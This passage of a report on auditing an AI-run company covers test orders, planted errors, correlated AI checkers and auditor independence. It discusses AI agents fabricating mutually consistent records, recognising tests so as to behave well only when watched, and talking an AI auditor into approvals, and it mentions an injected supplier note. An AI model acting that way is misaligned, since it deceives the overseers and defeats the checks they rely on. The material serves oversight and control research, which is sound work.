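Invented data can also fit a physical law too closely. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, compared measurements of an electrical circuit with data from a script that a language model had written. By Ohm's law, resistance equals voltage divided by current. In the real measurements, the resistance typically differed from this value by about 0.006 ohms, because every instrument has some error. In the invented data, the difference was less than a quadrillionth of an ohm, presumably because the script had calculated one quantity from the other two. They conclude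 that language models can't produce valid data for new experiments, but one circuit is far too little evidence for that. A forger could also hide this clue by adding small random errors.

### Records that have to agree

Every sale a company makes leaves traces in many records. Suppose the distributor's agents report 10,000 orders but ship only 9,000. If the average order weighs 12 kilograms, the haulage bills should cover 120 tonnes but will cover only 108. Customers' payments and the distributor's purchases of cardboard boxes will also be about 10% too low. The electricity bill is less useful, because the warehouse lights stay on however many orders go out. Making the digits in the 1,000 false orders look realistic doesn't remove any of these mismatches.

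Some mismatches between invented numbers and other records are expensive to fix. If a company invents 1,000 orders a month at $400 each, it adds $400,000 to its monthly sales. At a sales tax of 8%, it would have to pay the tax office an extra $32,000 every month to make its tax records agree with its ledger.

Records of orders, freight and payments shouldn't agree perfectly. Customers return goods, and parcels ordered on the last day of March leave in April. If the records match to the kilogram and the cent every month, someone may have calculated them from one another.

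An agent that writes all the records can make them agree, apart from the small discrepancies expected in real records. It can invent 1,000 orders, derive a delivery note, a tax entry and a payment from each, and add a realistic number of returns and late parcels. The records agree because they all come from the same invented orders. Asking for more files wouldn't help, just as McKesson's auditors gained nothing from documents that supported one another.

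The agents also have years of real orders to copy. They could take last March's orders, change the dates and customers, and alter each amount by a few dollars. The result would have natural digit patterns and relationships between the columns. The board could look for near-duplicates, as Data Colada did, but only if it had kept its own copy of last year's orders.

The board therefore needs to get at least one of the linked records directly from an outside source, such as the haulage company. It should also get the agents' report before the agents see the haulage bills. Otherwise the agents could make the number of orders fit the weight on those bills and inflate the prices instead, and the accountant would notice only by comparing the sales with the customers' payments at the bank.

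## What do unannounced tests and test transactions add?

Haulage bills can show roughly how many orders the distributor shipped, but not whether its agents recorded a customer's complaint about a broken kettle. The board can find out by having someone buy a kettle and complain about it. Because the board arranged the purchase and the complaint, it knows what the company's report should contain before the agents write it. If the complaint is missing, the board can tell that the report is wrong without having to reconstruct what happened.

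### Mystery shoppers and matched pairs

Retail chains run unannounced tests by hiring mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers, follow a script and, as soon as they leave, write down what happened. The chain can compare their notes with the branch's own records. At Andon Market, a mystery shopper waiting at the door would have independently recorded the late opening that Luna logged as "no issue".

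Some false reports are harder to expose because each case looks reasonable. A landlord who discriminates can tell every unwanted applicant that the flat has just been let, and sometimes this will be true. Investigators therefore use paired testing, in which they send two people of different races, with the same income and references, to ask about the same flat, and compare the answers over many pairs.

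Suppose the distributor's agents report that they judge all refund claims by the same rules, and the board tests this by having 100 pairs of customers make equivalent claims, one from a rich district and one from a poor district. In 75 pairs the agents treat both customers alike, in 20 only the richer one gets a refund, and in 5 only the poorer one does. If the address made no difference, the 25 unequal pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance only about 4 times in 1,000. Paired tests like this invented one can refute a claim even when every refusal letter in the files supports it. The two claims in each pair should be worded slightly differently, or the agents may notice the copies, and the board should decide at random which customer uses which wording.

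### Insurance for people who don't exist

The US government subsidizes health insurance that people buy through a federal marketplace, which is supposed to verify who they are and what they earn. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that investigators submitted four applications under invented identities in October 2024, two on the website and two by telephone through insurance brokers. The brokers' software flagged the applicants' Social Security numbers as unverified, but the brokers completed the applications by calling the marketplace's call centre. The marketplace approved all four applications and paid insurers about $2,350 a month for them.

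For 2025, GAO created 20 fictitious applicants. It gave up on one when a broker stopped responding. The marketplace approved the other 19 but later cancelled one policy because the applicant hadn't proved citizenship. The remaining 18 policies were still active in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

In one of the 2024 cases, the marketplace told the applicant that it had verified their income from the documents they submitted, although they had not submitted any. An auditor reading the marketplace's file might well have accepted the income as verified, but GAO knew that the documents did not exist.

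GAO also searched the marketplace's data on real applicants and found a single Social Security number on more than 125 policies in 2023. Such a search covers millions of people, but it can't easily separate identity theft from typing errors. GAO knows that its invented applicants are fake, but it warns that the results don't generalize to everyone enrolled. The 18 policies that remained in force show that the checks are easy to get past, as they were when GAO ran similar tests for 2014 to 2016, but not that most enrolments are false.

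### Testing police officers

Police forces use integrity tests to find out how officers behave when they think nobody is watching. For instance, an undercover officer might hand in a wallet as lost property to see whether officers record all the cash. New York's police department runs two kinds of test, according to CSVR (2003), a South African research centre. Targeted tests are aimed at officers the department has information about, while in random tests even the organizers don't know exactly which officers will turn up.

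DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2021) reports that police in New South Wales, Australia, carried out 90 integrity tests in 1999, with a failure rate of 37%. The tests led to 51 criminal charges. Only 54% of these were against police officers, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. The rest were against other staff and civilians, so the tests exposed people the force may not have been looking for.

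The 37% doesn't estimate how many officers were corrupt, because these 90 tests were presumably aimed at suspects. Prenzler and Ronken (2001), in *Police Integrity Testing in Australia*, found that no Australian agency had introduced random tests except for drugs and alcohol. A New York programme staged about 90 confrontations in a year to see whether officers would turn violent, and recorded only four failures, according to City Journal's *Good Cops*. It also focused on particular officers, those with a reputation for losing their temper, but it tested a different kind of misconduct. A board that wants to know how often its agents misreport has to choose its tests at random, and separately from any it aims at agents it suspects.

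Tests can also change what people report. DCAF describes a 58% rise in internal reports of corruption in Moldova after testing began, and a large increase in attempted bribes reported by New York officers. It attributes the Moldovan rise to a weaker code of silence. Another likely reason is that officers can't tell whether a bribe offer is a test, so reporting it is the safe choice.

### Three hundred secret orders

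Suppose the distributor's board recruits 300 people to each place an ordinary order during the month. Each keeps the receipt and notes what arrived and when, and some ask for refunds. After the agents hand over their list of the month's 10,000 orders, the accountant looks for the 300 test orders and checks every detail against the buyers' records.

If the agents report all 300 test orders correctly, the same formula as for the pallets lets the board be 95% confident that they misreport less than about 1% of orders, or 100 a month. This holds only if the agents can't tell the test orders from real ones.

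If the agents recognize a share r of the test orders and take care to report those correctly, the limit becomes:

highest plausible misreporting rate ≈ 1% ÷ (1 − r)

The limit is 2% if they recognize half of the test orders and 10% if they recognize nine out of ten. In the second case, 1,000 orders a month could be misreported despite the perfect score.

The agents see every order, so they can look for signs of a test, such as new accounts, shared payment cards or a cluster of addresses near the board's office. The board can make this harder by recruiting existing customers to place the test orders and refunding them privately. It can also check how well the tests are hidden by giving an unconnected AI system a copy of the order list and asking it to pick the 300 orders most likely to be tests. Random guessing would find about nine of them. If the system finds 100, the distributor's agents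 could probably do the same. The test orders also need to represent the company's whole business, because 300 orders for kettles would not show how the agents report wholesale contracts.

Even if the agents can't tell test orders from real ones, the testers know only about the orders they placed. A report could record all 300 of those correctly and also contain 1,000 invented orders. To find the invented ones, the board has to start from the agents' list and ask customers or the bank about the orders on it.

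But a test can reveal whether agents claim work that nobody did. The board could ask the haulage company to hold back a few test parcels and see whether the agents report them as delivered. The board could also ask a supplier to send 38 cartons with a delivery note for 40. If the stock list then shows 40, either nobody counted the cartons or the agents ignored the count.

### Planting errors to test a checker

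Many companies have an internal checker, which at an AI-run organization may be another agent. If the checker reports 120 errors in a month's invoices, the board doesn't know whether that is nearly all of the errors or only half. The board can estimate this by planting errors and counting how many the checker finds.

Suppose the checking agent's copy of the records includes 50 planted wrong invoices, and the agent finds 40 of them along with 120 real errors. If it catches real errors at the same 80% rate, there were about 150 and it missed about 30. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 66% to 90%, so the agent may have missed between about 13 and 60 real errors.

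The estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. A board that plants crude errors, such as invoices with the wrong year, may measure a catch rate of 100% while the agent overlooks every subtle mistake in pricing. Copying errors that people have found in the company's past records works better. The board should also keep the list of planted errors where no agent can read it, and make sure none of these errors gets into the real accounts.

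### Cars that recognized the test

Regulators in the United States measured a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on a set of rollers called a dynamometer and followed a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen used this predictability to cheat, according to a statement of facts that the company accepted in its plea agreement with the Justice Department.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were developing a diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realized that they could not both meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and produce a car that enough people would buy. The engineers instead wrote software that recognized the standard test sequence and ran the emissions controls fully only during a test. Some engineers objected, but a supervisor decided to continue and told them, in substance, not to get caught. On the road, the car's nitrogen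 oxide emissions were sometimes 35 times the limit.

By 2012, parts were failing in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and they added a check for steering wheel movement, since the wheel stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new software in older cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

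Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same reassuring result. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, instead paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. The team also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

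The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the five routes, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed within the limit except on the mountain route. Both Volkswagens had passed the researchers' tests in the California regulator's laboratory. The Passat emitted 0.016 grams per kilometre there and an average of 0.26 grams on the long drive, about 16 times as much.

Thompson and colleagues had scanned the cars for faults and found none. Cold engines usually pollute more, but the road tests began with warm engines, so cold starts couldn't explain the difference either. They tested only three cars and limited their conclusions to those. Their measurements showed that the laboratory results did not match these cars' emissions on the road, but did not show the cause.

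Regulators took more than a year to get the explanation. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, and its employees gave the Californian regulator false reasons for them, such as driving patterns. Regulators ran more tests, asked increasingly specific questions and threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating two weeks later. Meanwhile, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents.

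The same regulator had asked whether Audi's larger diesel engines had the problem. Audi's employees said in March 2015 that they did not, and the regulator approved the cars the next day, but those engines also had a cheating device. The scheme covered about 590,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen agreed to pay a total penalty of $4.3 billion (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*).

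AI models sometimes seem to recognize tests as well. Xu and colleagues suspected this in 2026 after Claude Opus 5 deceived less often when given stronger inducements to do so. The distributor's agents might recognize an inspection by its date, the format of a question or an unfamiliar login, so the board should vary these details and compare results from announced and secret tests. If the agents report all 300 announced test orders correctly but get 12 of 300 secret ones wrong, they may be reporting more carefully when they know they are being tested.

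### Objections to secret tests

Integrity tests deceive people, and some may tempt them into misconduct they would not otherwise have considered. According to *Integrity testing*, a court would probably find entrapment if a test offered inducements that aren't a normal part of the job. Ideally, the test should be indistinguishable from a situation that occurs naturally. This also makes it more accurate, because people can easily recognize an absurdly large bribe as a test, and their response to it is weak evidence of how they ordinarily behave. A test order avoids most of the problem because it tempts nobody and only checks whether the order is recorded correctly.

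People at the distributor could still suffer from a test meant for its agents. A warehouse worker who signs for 40 cartons when 38 arrived might be careless, or might have trusted the supplier. The board should tell staff that secret tests take place and should not punish anyone over a single mistake. The Australian Federal Police Association opposed integrity tests for its members, but told an Australian parliamentary committee that if they were introduced, it would want an outside watchdog to run them under strict rules. The committee supported tests in principle, provided they were targeted and not random. Targeting tests limits how many innocent people are deceived, but it also means the results can't show how common misconduct is.

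The committee also considered tests expensive and slow. At $400 each, the distributor's 300 orders come to $120,000, but the company gets this money back as sales. The remaining cost is delivery, the testers' pay and any goods the company can't resell. The accountant also has to take the test orders out of the sales figures. Road tests were cheap compared with the fraud they exposed. Thiruvengadam puts the award for the West Virginia project at about $69,387. But that comparison is made in hindsight, and most tests of honest companies will find nothing.

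Secret tests may also damage trust. Employees who suspect every awkward customer of being a tester may become guarded or follow rules too rigidly. The increases in reporting in Moldova and New York suggest that tests don't necessarily make people keep quiet, but those figures don't measure morale. A board can reduce this risk by using test orders to check the agents' records rather than the workers' manners.

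## When does a second AI count as an independent check?

Secret test orders take money and people, while a second AI could read every record the distributor produces at very little cost. But its approval is worth less if it misses the same errors as the AI it is checking. If the bookkeeping agent and the checking agent both overlook a duplicate invoice, the board has paid for a second check and still doesn't know about the error.

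Suppose each agent has a probability p of missing a fault. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how far their misses coincide. At 0, a miss by one agent reveals nothing about the other, and at 1 they always miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the chance that a fault gets past both. For two equally good agents, it is:

chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each agent misses 10% of faults, the results are:

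| Correlation ρ | Faults that both miss | Share of the first agent's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |

In all three rows, the second agent catches 90% of faults when it works alone. A board that knows only a checker's accuracy therefore can't tell how much the checker would add.

More checkers help less than their number suggests. If every pair has the same correlation, n checkers carry as much information as this many independent ones:

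effective number of checkers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten people from one village give a pollster less information about a country than ten people from all over it. The effective number of checkers can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, nine checkers count as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand count as just under 2.

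### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write the same program, and the system acts on the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote an anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases and then ran on a million random ones.

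Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, more than one program failed. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that this would have happened in only about 126 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The shared mistakes occurred at both universities. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but allowed for only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) that indicate a line. The students had not copied from each other. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people get them wrong in the same way. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent such failures.

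Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had originally claimed that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies. The agents wrote 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. More than one program failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

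Majority voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. Voting was most useful against the occasional very bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group of three. Voting couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

### What panels of AI judges are worth

AI developers often have several models judge the same answer and accept the majority's verdict. Researchers have measured how much independent information these panels provide.

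*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by the majority of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with less than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

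The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. The last four judges added only 0.22 to the effective number of judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, so longer explanations didn't make them more independent. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number of judges was only 2.67.

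*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested five small, publicly downloadable models, each with two sets of instructions, on choosing the better of two answers. These ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, tested seven models, each with three different prompts, on checking product descriptions. The correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

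Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number, 3.51, measures lost information. It doesn't predict the majority's accuracy or mean that three or four judges could replace the ten. The effective number calculated from the votes can even rise as the majority becomes less accurate. It did so, rising from 3.4 to 6.0, when they changed the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias failed together.

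### Does another company's model help?

Researchers disagree about how much a board gains by buying the checker from a different AI company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. In Kohli's panel, however, two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, hardly more than the 0.39 for models from different companies. Each of the three most similar pairs in the panel combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found average correlations of 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models.

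Scarinci and colleagues did find a benefit from using different models. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. But their baseline was repeated use of the same model, while Kohli compared different models from the same company with models from different companies. Both results could be right if replacing a copy with a different model helps a little and which company made the model matters less.

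Accuracy may matter more. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three combined were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

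The correlation between a leading model and a small downloadable one was only 0.07. It was lower partly because a model that is wrong 8% of the time can't share most of the errors of one that is wrong a third of the time. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. A board that wants correct answers shouldn't choose weak checkers just because they make different mistakes.

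The board can measure the correlation between two agents' errors on its own records by giving both agents the same planted errors. Suppose it plants 200 wrong invoices and each agent misses 20. If the agents' misses are independent, they should have about 2 in common. If they have 11 in common, the correlation is about 0.5, regardless of which companies made the agents.

### What else the checkers share

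Ghanem and Al-Bander explain correlated errors with a model from reliability engineering. Each component that a checker shares with the agent it checks, such as the language model or a data connection, has some chance of making both miss a fault. If a shared language model makes both miss 4% of faults and a shared data connection makes both miss 2%, together these components make them miss 5.9% (1 − 0.96 × 0.98). Adding more checkers with the same components can't reduce the share of missed faults below that. Two unrelated reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 1%.

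A checker can run on a different language model and still share a great deal with the distributor's agents:

| What they share | A fault both could miss | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | A hidden instruction in a supplier's note to ignore a missing delivery | Ordinary software that compares orders with deliveries |
| The data connection | It cuts off the order list after 8,000 of 10,000 entries | A count of parcels from the haulage company |
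| A software tool | A currency converter uses last month's rates | Exchange rates from the bank |
| The instructions | They value stock at selling price instead of cost | A person who knows the accounting rules |

Two checking services with different names may rent the same model from the same vendor. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade this kind of independence from 0 to 3, and allow at most 1 if the vendor won't disclose what its system runs on. They also want to know what is actually running, because one safety filter shipped with most of its rules switched off and gave no warning.

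The model's numbers are much less certain than its logic. Its most striking result is that a company's own audit team, using a second agent from the same model family, would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. (This figure is unrelated to the 5.9% above.) Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the second agent's misses come from causes it shares with the first, so it catches 9.9% of the faults the first agent missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what it finds. With other values they consider plausible, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

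The same caution applies to the comparison between an outside audit firm and an internal team, which also rests on assumed values. The outside firm uses the audited company's own model family and finds 8.9% of the faults in the worst case, while the internal team uses different models and better-protected records and finds 51.6%. Whatever values are assumed, sharing fewer components can't raise the correlation in this model, and no checker can find a fault that left no trace in the records.

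We also don't know whether some faults would get past any number of similar checkers. Using a correlation close to the one in Kohli's panel, and assuming that each checker misses 10% of faults, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that up to 4.6% of faults might. But with the same correlation, the figure could be zero if hard faults are likely, rather than certain, to fool each checker. To find out, researchers would have to give the same known faults to groups of three or more checkers, because comparing pairs can't settle the question. Nobody has yet done this for audits of AI agents.

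### A checker that hears an explanation

Even a checker that starts with an independent view may lose it. Auditors usually let managers respond to a finding, since the finding may be wrong. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a May 2026 post by Krishnan on the blog Strange Loop Canon, tested how such a response affects an AI auditor. The 150 cases concerned purchases, access requests, and disclosures about AI models. In each, an AI agent defended a decision with evidence that fell just short of what the rules required. The auditor gave a private first verdict, read the agent's reply in most cases, and then gave a final verdict.

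In one scenario, the agent wanted to certify an AI model that performed well overall but poorly for small businesses. The auditor noticed the problem. The agent conceded that its evidence was incomplete but argued that the company could disclose the weakness and test it later.

In 12% of cases, the auditor objected to the decision, then approved it without receiving any new admissible evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish as evidence reduced this to 4%. When the agent couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases.

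Twenty-five cases are too few to show that the risk disappears without a reply. If the true error rate were 12%, the auditor would have about a 4% chance of making no mistakes in 25 cases. The post also doesn't name the models. It is evidence that explanations can sway an AI auditor, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do.

Krishnan suggests that an auditor that has objected to missing evidence may approve in its final verdict only if the evidence arrives, or if the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. He admits that this rule is strict, because a better argument about the same facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. The rule seems reasonable for stock and money. If the checking agent can't account for 200 pallets and the warehouse agent replies that they are in transit, the checking agent should ask the haulage company before it withdraws the finding.

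The board could also limit what the audited agent sees. With the reminder, all the remaining failures occurred in the disclosure cases, especially where the agent could read the auditor's full reasoning and address the exact point in doubt. The checker can ask for the missing delivery record without revealing what it would accept.

### When a second AI adds value

A second AI is most useful when it has evidence the first one didn't write. A copy of the bookkeeping agent could discover an invented payment if it had direct access to the bank's records, while another company's model that read only the distributor's files could be fooled by a matching invoice. A fresh look at the same work also has some value, as Sion and April's independent verifier showed.

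When a fixed rule can settle the question, ordinary software is a better checker than another language model. A persuasive explanation has no effect on a program that matches invoice numbers against orders, and anyone can rerun the program to confirm the result. But the program finds only the faults its programmer thought of. If it reads the orders through the agents' data connection, it will also miss any orders that the connection leaves out.

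AI checkers can also help people decide what to review. Two correlated checkers may agree and both be wrong, but if they give different answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong. Scarinci and colleagues used disagreement to check AI-generated labels for 12,726 products. The panel disagreed with 1,416 of the labels, and experts decided those cases. The researchers accepted the other 11,310 labels, but an expert reviewed a sample of 400 and overturned 12. From this sample, they estimate that 2.37% of the accepted labels, or about 270, were wrong. The AI judgments cost $290.50, not counting the experts' time.

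Without the sample of 400, the researchers would have had no estimate of the errors that the panel shared with the labeling system. The distributor's board needs a similar sample of the records that both agents approved.

A second AI can make the approved records slightly worse. Suppose the first agent approves 10,000 orders, 100 of them false. If the second catches none of the false orders but wrongly rejects 200 genuine ones, the share of approved orders that are false rises from 1% to 1.02%.

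People also miss the same hard cases, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That is about twice the figure for the AI panels, but the comparison favours people because their majority answer counted as correct even when it was wrong. An accountant shares no software with the bookkeeping agent, yet a well-forged delivery note could fool them both. The board will usually learn more by sending her to the warehouse than by asking her to reread files two agents have already approved.

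## Who should appoint and pay the checker?

An accountant who counts the pallets herself may still report a false number if the people she is checking hired her and can replace her. Many outside auditors are in this position because the company they audit chooses and pays them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how far these auditors' reports were from the truth, and what changed when someone else chose and paid them.

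### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original rules, each factory hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send the results to the factory and the state regulator. The state certified audit teams and reviewed them every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

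Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors and factories told them a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories in the study under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At the prices factories paid, many auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements they reported.

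The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which lasted two years:

| | Old rules (240 factories) | New rules (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
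| Who rechecked the readings | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, so that the researchers could compare both groups of auditors with an independent measurement. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, including 73% just below it, at 75 to 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of these factories exceeded the limit and only 19% were just below it.

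For all pollutants together, auditors under the old rules reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new rules reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some of the gap may have come from real differences in pollution, because factories knew the audit dates and could run their filters on those days, while the colleges arrived unannounced. But factories under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and cleaner air on audit days wouldn't easily explain why so many readings were just below the limit.

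Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement either. Among audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

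### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few very dirty factories under the old rules made the average reduction look larger. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

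The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom closed a factory or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding the limit, but often did so, or threatened to, when readings were more than ten times the limit. The factories with the highest readings therefore had the most to lose from an honest report.

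Reported pollution was higher under the new rules even though actual pollution fell. A board that appoints a stricter auditor may similarly receive more reports of errors even as its company improves.

### Which change mattered?

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected some to be ineffective alone. An auditor who was paid a flat fee but never rechecked could invent the readings and keep the money. If auditors were rechecked but not randomly assigned, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, because factories would still choose whom to hire.

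Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect. When it began in the second year, reported pollution at factories under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that central payment alone would make auditors honest.

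The study lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, factories again pay for their audits, but software now assigns the auditors and the fee is fixed. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, says the new scheme cited the experiment's findings. J-PAL doesn't report how accurate the audits have been since.

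### Pay that the other side can't know

A checker the company didn't choose may still take a bribe. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) uses a mathematical model to study how an authority can prevent this at the lowest cost.

Suppose a factory can save $40,000 by breaking a rule, and will face a $100,000 penalty if the inspector reports it. The authority discovers one in five false reports, and an inspector caught lying loses her bonus. With a bonus of $50,000, lying costs her $10,000 on average, so she will accept any bribe above that amount. To make the bribe cost as much as the factory saves, the authority has to pay a much larger bonus:

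bonus needed = gain from breaking the rule ÷ chance of discovering a false report = $40,000 ÷ 0.2 = $200,000

The authority could instead give this bonus to only 40% of inspectors, chosen at random, and nothing to the rest. The factory doesn't know which inspectors get the bonus. If it offers a small bribe, it has a 40% chance of meeting an inspector who refuses and reports it. The expected penalty is $40,000, which cancels the gain. A bribe large enough to persuade every inspector would also cost at least $40,000. The factory gains nothing either way, and the average bonus falls from $200,000 to $80,000. In this example, the best mixture of many different bonuses would reduce the average to about $47,000.

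Secret, random bonuses don't always help. Inspectors already differ in how reluctant they are to lie, and the factory can't see this either. Random bonuses work best if most inspectors have few scruples and the number of inspectors falls steadily as scruples get stronger. If strong scruples are more common than weak ones, paying everyone the same bonus can deter more violations for the same money. The idea also comes from theory rather than a field test.

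Inspectors may find unequal pay unfair, so Ortner and Chassang suggest varying how closely the authority watches each inspector instead. Honest inspectors lose nothing under this approach. The distributor's board could recheck some auditors' counts much more often than others' without telling the agents which ones.

An AI checker has no salary to lose, and the distributor's agents may not need to bribe it, since a persuasive explanation alone swayed the AI auditor in Krishnan's test. Secret rechecks might still deter agents that try to influence a checker only when they expect not to be caught, but nobody has shown this.

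### Audits of AI developers

The closest existing practice to auditing an AI-run organization is auditing an AI developer, a company such as Google or Anthropic that builds AI models. Auditors of developers examine the models and the company's safety practices rather than the stock lists or accounts of firms run by AI agents. But they face a similar problem, because the company they examine controls most of the evidence.

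*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit depends on trusting the developer. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. The best current assessments reach this level. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

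Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, which would require continuous verification. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so an honest and competent auditor working at level 1 or 2 can still miss a deliberate fraud.

The proposal also recommends rules to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditing and industry jobs. It calls for an urgent search for payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Several of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and may benefit if audits become common, but this recommendation could also cause such organizations to lose paying clients.

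### A test that neither side could read

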